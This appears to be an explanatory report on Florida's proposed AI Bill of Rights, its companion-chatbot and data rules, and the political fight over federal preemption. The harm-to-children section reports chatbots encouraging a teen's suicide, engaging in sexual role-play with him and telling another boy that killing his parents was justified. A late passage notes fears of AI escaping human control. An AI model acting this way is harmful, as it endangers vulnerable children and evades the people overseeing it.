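On June 11, 2026, after Politico reported that the White House was discussing a new preemption bill with allies in Congress, DeSantis wrote that preemption without "a sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech." The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026) called him the Republican Party's most vocal advocate of stronger state oversight.

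"Amnesty" is too strong a word for most of the proposals, because they left general state laws in force. Even without an AI Bill of Rights, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ten days before the post. He accused the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks and failing to protect children. The White House framework would have let states keep their fraud and consumer protection laws, so a similar suit could probably go ahead in large part.

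But the framework would also have stopped states from penalizing a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. Uthmeier was investigating whether ChatGPT had helped the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, and a company in OpenAI's position might well cite such a rule in its defense. DeSantis's word is close to accurate for claims like this, which try to hold a developer responsible for a user's crime.

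His post also implied that he would accept preemption if Congress passed good enough federal rules. He had earlier objected to blocking the states without a "coherent regulatory scheme," according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. That objection applies fully to the 2025 moratorium and largely to the March framework. It is much weaker against the Obernolte and Trahan draft or the package Marsha Blackburn was negotiating in June, since both included substantial federal rules. DeSantis did not say what a sensible framework would have to contain.

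### Harm to children

When DeSantis announced his plan on December 4, Megan Garcia of Orlando spoke beside him. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, at 14, after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia said the chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play with him and encouraged him to "come home" to it, and that an adult who did the same "would be in jail."

Garcia spoke again in Jupiter, where a mother from Texas said that a chatbot had urged her autistic son to harm himself and had told him that killing his parents was justified because they had taken away the app. He later attempted suicide.

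These accounts show that the products could fail terribly with vulnerable children, but not how often that happens or how much a chatbot contributed to a particular death. Courts would have to determine the chatbot's role in a death from the full record. A legislature can require parental controls without settling either question, but the answers matter for how strict the rules should be.

The administration did not openly disagree with DeSantis about protecting children. At the signing of the December order, David Sacks said of child safety, "We're not pushing back on that." The disagreement was over whether to trust that assurance, and the White House's letter against Utah's bill gave states reason to doubt it. Bullock pointed out in 2025 that "child safety" is so loose a category that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it, and that the administration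 might therefore not want to exempt everything under that label.

The argument about children also supports only part of DeSantis's plan. It doesn't justify, for example, his proposals to stop utilities from charging customers for data centers and to stop local governments from contracting for Chinese AI tools.

### How Republicans divided

Few of the Republicans who opposed Trump on this thought that Congress should never preempt state AI laws. On the day Trump signed the December order, Utah governor Spencer Cox said he would have preferred an executive order that did not try to bar state laws, because states "must help protect children and families" while the country develops AI. Josh Hawley objected that month to the preemption provision proposed for the defense bill. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies criticized the administration's process, saying that a populist movement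 should not "cut out the people" on such an important question. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, blamed Sacks, who he said was "completely" misleading the president.

Byron Donalds's dissent was the most awkward for the White House because Donalds, a congressman, was running to succeed DeSantis as governor with Trump's endorsement. On June 1, 2026, he said that he had a "slight disagreement" with Trump and that states "do need to lead" in setting rules for AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). His reason was that it is very hard to get good policy through Congress. This argument differs from DeSantis's complaint about amnesty, and it would be much weaker if Congress did pass a good law.

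Other Republicans were willing to bargain over preemption. Blackburn had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, but after the December order she promised to work with Trump on the federal framework. Obernolte was willing to pair preemption with real duties for developers. DeSantis's position was close to theirs if he meant what he wrote in his June post, although he was far more hostile to the White House's efforts than either of them.

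On the other side, Ted Cruz stood next to Trump at the signing, and House leaders Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise backed preemption in Congress. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was noncommittal. When asked in December 2025 about adding preemption to the defense bill, he called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in," according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*.

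Loyalty to Trump does not explain the division very well. Donalds had his endorsement, and both Bannon and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led the governors' protest against the moratorium, had worked in his White House. Holding state office explains it somewhat better, since governors and state legislators stood to lose power. Republican legislators helped pass the Minnesota ban and Illinois's rules for advanced AI almost unanimously. But Hawley and Blackburn sat in the US Senate, and Daniel Perez, who sided with Trump, led a state House.

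### Was DeSantis positioning himself?

The Washington Examiner noted in June 2026 that people had mentioned DeSantis as a possible presidential candidate in 2028. He was in his last year as governor and had lost the 2024 Republican nomination to Trump. The AI issue let him fight unpopular companies and present himself as a defender of children. He plainly had the politics in mind when he called preemption "bad policy and even worse politics" in a June post.

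DeSantis's behavior in December fits this reading less well. He played down the conflict, saying that his plan was consistent with Trump's order, although a candidate who wanted to stand out would have had reason to exaggerate it. He had also been hinting at AI legislation for months before the order. Donalds, who depended on Trump's support and had good reason to avoid a quarrel with him, came to a similar view about state regulation.

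DeSantis may well have believed what he said and also expected to benefit from it. He objected to preemption without federal rules both before the December order and six months after it, so his ambitions matter less than they would if his position had shifted with them.

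## Florida's AI Bill of Rights in the legislature

The plan DeSantis announced on December 4, 2025 was broader than the bill the Florida Senate later passed. It had one part on AI products and another on data centers, according to the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025). Among other things, DeSantis wanted to prohibit companies from offering "licensed" therapy through AI, stop insurers from denying or adjusting a claim based solely on AI, and let state regulators inspect the models insurers used.

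Senator Tom Leek, an Ormond Beach Republican, filed the bill, SB 482, on December 22. He left out the therapy ban and the insurance rules, as MultiState's *Inside Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"* notes, and said the bill was about consumer protection, "not the universe of things that could be done." The omission of the therapy ban is odd because Senate President Ben Albritton later used therapy as his example of why Florida needed the bill. In the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said it was "not moral" for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment. SB 482 would have let a computer give that advice as long as it identified itself.

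The data center proposals went into a separate bill, SB 484. DeSantis wanted to stop utilities from charging residents more to support very large data centers, deny the technology companies taxpayer subsidies, and let local governments keep data centers out.

In February the Senate Appropriations Committee also expanded SB 482 to cover AI teaching tools, which DeSantis had not included in his announcement. Schools could not give students access to these tools before sixth grade, except under staff supervision or to help English learners and students with disabilities. Parents of older children could opt out.

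### What the bill would have required

SB 482 lists twelve rights, such as the right to know whether someone used AI to make a political advertisement. The list has almost no legal effect because, under the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), the text the chamber passed, it creates no new rights and residents may exercise those listed only "in accordance with existing law." The bill would instead have changed the law by imposing duties on companies, government agencies and schools.

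The strictest duties concerned companion chatbots. The bill defined these as systems that can meet a user's social needs by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempted customer service bots, simple voice assistants, school tools and video game characters that talk only about the game. It is unclear whether a general assistant like ChatGPT would have counted, since people use it for company as well as work. That might have depended on how often the assistant asked emotional questions that went beyond a direct reply.

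The bill would have required companion chatbot platforms to refuse an account to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. A consenting parent could get copies of every conversation, limit the hours and days of use, and block contact with other people on the platform. The platform would also have had to alert the parent promptly if the child expressed a wish to harm himself or someone else. Of these provisions, the alert most directly addressed the deaths and injuries that parents had described at DeSantis's events. Access to every conversation is harder to justify for a 17-year-old, whom the bill treated the same as a small child.

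The bill did not specify how platforms should determine a user's age. In *Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami Law Review comment, Martinez expected the consent rule to force platforms to verify ages in practice. That could mean collecting more personal information from all users, including adults. Legislators had not resolved the problem by the end of the session, according to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*. But a platform would have broken the chatbot rules only if it acted knowingly or recklessly, so a platform deceived by a child would probably not have broken them.

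Adults would have noticed the bill mainly through pop-ups telling them that they were not talking to a human. Anyone offering a bot to Floridians would have had to show this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every hour after that. Minors on companion platforms would also have received an hourly reminder to take a break. MultiState noted that a federal judge had blocked a Colorado law requiring pop-up warnings for minors on social media every 30 minutes, because it probably violated the First Amendment. Florida's notice might have fared better because it states a fact that hardly anyone would dispute.

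The rule on personal data was the broadest in the bill. It would have barred an "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless the company first removed identifying details. Florida's existing privacy law covers only certain technology companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. SB 482 had no such threshold, and its definition included any business that "implements artificial intelligence technology." The only other exception was for disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes. Read literally, the rule would have stopped an online shop that used AI from giving a customer's address to a delivery company, even with the customer's permission, though a court might have read the poorly drafted text more sensibly.

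The likeness provision would have changed existing law less. Florida already lets people sue anyone who uses their name or image commercially without consent, and SB 482 would have explicitly included images made with generative AI. A person could recover losses, a reasonable royalty and punitive damages. The provision would not have covered malicious deepfakes with no commercial purpose, though Florida has separate laws on sexual and political deepfakes.

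Finally, the bill would have prohibited state and local agencies from buying AI from companies owned by, controlled by or headquartered in a "foreign country of concern". The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Since 2023, Florida had banned contracts with such companies only if the contracts gave access to personal information. DeSantis had asked for a broader ban on agencies using DeepSeek or any other Chinese-made AI tool. Because the bill's ban was based on the seller, an agency could apparently still have hired an American company that ran a Chinese model.

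The Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general heads, would have enforced the rules on chatbots, notices and data, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. It could have given a company 45 days to fix a problem first, but not a companion platform that had willfully or knowingly disregarded a child's age. A child could also have sued a companion platform for up to $10,000 over a knowing or reckless violation. The bill preserved other legal remedies, so a family could still have brought a wrongful death suit.

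### How much of the bill the December order's exceptions covered

DeSantis maintained that his plan was consistent with Trump's December order, but four provisions of SB 482 vary widely in how well they fit the order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and government purchasing.

Parental consent for chatbot accounts fits the order's child safety exception on any ordinary reading, and the ban on contracts with Chinese AI firms fits the exception for government purchasing at least as well. The hourly notice is harder to place. It is arguably a safety measure for children, but the bill required it for adults too, and none of the exceptions covers consumer disclosures. It also resembles the compelled disclosures that the order targets. No exception covers the limits on selling personal data, unless the president's advisers chose to add one under "other topics."

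The advisers could therefore have respected the exceptions and still asked Congress to override most of the bill's provisions for adults. DeSantis had a stronger case on the provisions about children and state contracts.

### Two votes in the Senate

The Senate Commerce and Tourism Committee approved SB 482 by 10 to 0 on January 21, 2026, Appropriations approved it 18 to 0 on February 18, and the full Senate passed it 35 to 2 on March 4, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026). The bill died in the House on March 13 without a vote. A House version, HB 1395, was referred to four committees, but none of them heard it.

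The two senators who voted no, Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, were Republicans. Grall thought the bill was too weak. She wanted schools to get a parent's permission before giving a child an AI teaching tool, but the bill instead required parents to opt out, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’*. The Senate adopted a substitute from Leek that kept the opt-out.

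DeSantis tried again to get the AI bill passed in a special session he had already called to redraw Florida's congressional districts. On April 15, he added AI and "medical freedom," chiefly looser vaccine rules, to its agenda. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D. The session opened at noon on April 28, and the Senate passed SB 2-D and adjourned for the day by 12:25, according to the Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026). The vote was 37 to 1, with Leek absent. Gaetz switched to yes, and every Democrat voted for the bill.

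Grall cast the only vote against the bill. She argued that the opt-out was "permissive" and that the bill's words "do not match up with actual rights" (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). She said parents would wrongly believe the legislature had protected their children.

Her complaint about permission applied only to schools, since the bill required a parent's consent for companion chatbots. She was largely correct about the list of rights, because the bill stated that the list created none. But she went too far in suggesting that the bill did nothing meaningful. It would have required an alert to parents whose child talked of suicide, a real protection that the attorney general could have enforced.

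SB 2-D reached the House the same day and died in a subcommittee on April 29, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026).

### Why Perez refused

In a November 2025 memo announcing the House's week of AI hearings, Speaker Daniel Perez wrote that AI could "harm emotionally vulnerable users," according to Costeines (2025), in *Florida House to Assess Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence on State*. He objected to the bill because he thought the federal government should make the rules. On March 4 he told reporters that the White House and the Florida House were "on the same page" and that he expected the White House to act "at the right time" to protect children, according to Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*.

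In April he argued that neither Trump's order nor the proposed federal legislation contained a mandate for states to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence" (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). He had the law backward, since a state does not need a federal mandate to protect its consumers.

Perez made a better argument on April 28, when he called AI "bigger than just one state" and said he hoped Congress would pass something. If it did not, he said, "the state's got to do what we have to do," according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. Preferring one national rule and waiting a while for it is reasonable, but Perez did not say how long Florida should wait. Leek said anyone counting on Congress should be prepared to wait "a very long time," according to WPTV's *Not dead yet*.

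Perez also gave the procedural reason that no House member had filed an AI bill before the special session. But the House had received the Senate's bill and could have voted on it. In the regular session, a House member had filed a version of the bill, and it did not get a hearing either.

The feud between Perez and DeSantis is a more likely explanation. The legislature had mostly given DeSantis what he wanted for years, but under Perez the House had repeatedly resisted him. On April 28 Perez also refused to take up the vaccine bill, saying he was "uncomfortable" with loosening school vaccine requirements that had worked for decades, a reason unrelated to deference to Washington. DeSantis had made compromise harder by releasing a video an hour before the session in which he asked whether legislators would vote for Floridians or for "the digital Epsteins," meaning technology billionaires.

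The feud cannot explain everything, though, because the House did take up the new congressional map that DeSantis wanted. By early March, House committees had also twice approved a data center bill, HB 1007, similar to SB 484, which the Senate had already passed. Data centers were another DeSantis priority, but the December order's exceptions left that subject to the states. This pattern fits Perez's stated reason fairly well, since he was willing to work on the governor's proposals where they did not conflict with the president's.

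White House officials had also contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, though a source close to the House leadership said Perez was already against it. The source had an interest in making Perez look independent. Still, Perez had little to gain from helping DeSantis and plenty to gain from agreeing with Trump, so he may not have needed much persuading.

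Industry groups also wanted the bill to fail. In January the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wrote to the Senate to oppose the bill, which its state policy manager said would add compliance burdens "without delivering clear safety benefits." Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) tied to Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Perez in the week before the special session. After the session the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) praised Perez for stopping a bill that the group considered broad and vague. That criticism was fair, at least of the data provision.

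The simplest explanation for Perez's decision is that he agreed with the White House and, given his feud with DeSantis, saw no reason to make an exception for him. The evidence doesn't show that the industry bought the decision. The endorsement came more than a month after Perez had first refused to take up the bill, so it looks more like a reward than a cause. A pro-AI super PAC also gave $5 million in March to Byron Donalds, who sided with the states in June anyway.

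### The suit against OpenAI

Without the bill, Florida's main action against an AI company came from Attorney General James Uthmeier, whom DeSantis had appointed. In April, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. According to Latin Times, he filed a civil suit on June 1, which he said was the first by any state against the company, alleging that OpenAI had "knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT" while concealing serious risks, and that the chatbot had given children dangerous answers about self-harm, violence and planning crimes.

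The suit gives some support to the view that Florida could manage without new legislation, since the state could sue a large AI company under existing law. The bill's companion chatbot rules might not even have applied to ChatGPT, in which case they would have added little to this suit.

A lawsuit is a slow way to set rules for a whole industry. Uthmeier has to prove what OpenAI knew, what it told the public and what harm followed. SB 482 would have allowed him to act against a companion platform that knowingly let a child open an account without a parent's consent, even if no one had yet been hurt.

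### A new speaker in November 2026

Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, succeeded Perez and opened the new term on November 17, 2026 by calling on the House to act urgently on AI. The chamber had deferred to the federal government for two years, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan. Garrison announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to examine AI and oversee the state's technology services, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

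This was a clear but not sudden break with Perez. In January, Garrison had predicted that AI would be the session's biggest source of tension apart from property taxes, according to Jax Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026). Perez had indicated in April that Garrison would take up the subject if Congress did not.

Garrison also worried that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that people could no longer understand or control them, a danger that DeSantis's bill, SB 482, would have done nothing about. He said many in the technology industry expected such systems within a year or two, and told the House, "This is not science fiction." The state laws that come closest to addressing this danger are those of California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful models, which the FRONTIER Act in Congress would restrict. If Garrison's committee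 follows those states, Florida could come into more direct conflict with federal preemption than it would have under DeSantis's bill.

The old bill still has supporters in the legislature. The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, voted for SB 2-D in April, although he named the cost of living as a top priority for the new term. The House Democratic leader, Christine Hunschofsky, sponsored her own AI bill in 2026 and now leads 50 members, her party's largest House caucus in decades.

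DeSantis's term ends on January 5, 2027, eight weeks before the next regular session opens on March 2, and term limits kept him from running again. In April, a Florida Republican operative suggested to Mitchell that DeSantis could call another special session after Perez left the speakership in November. Without a special session, any bill will go to DeSantis's successor, who will also be a Republican because the party narrowly held the governorship in November.
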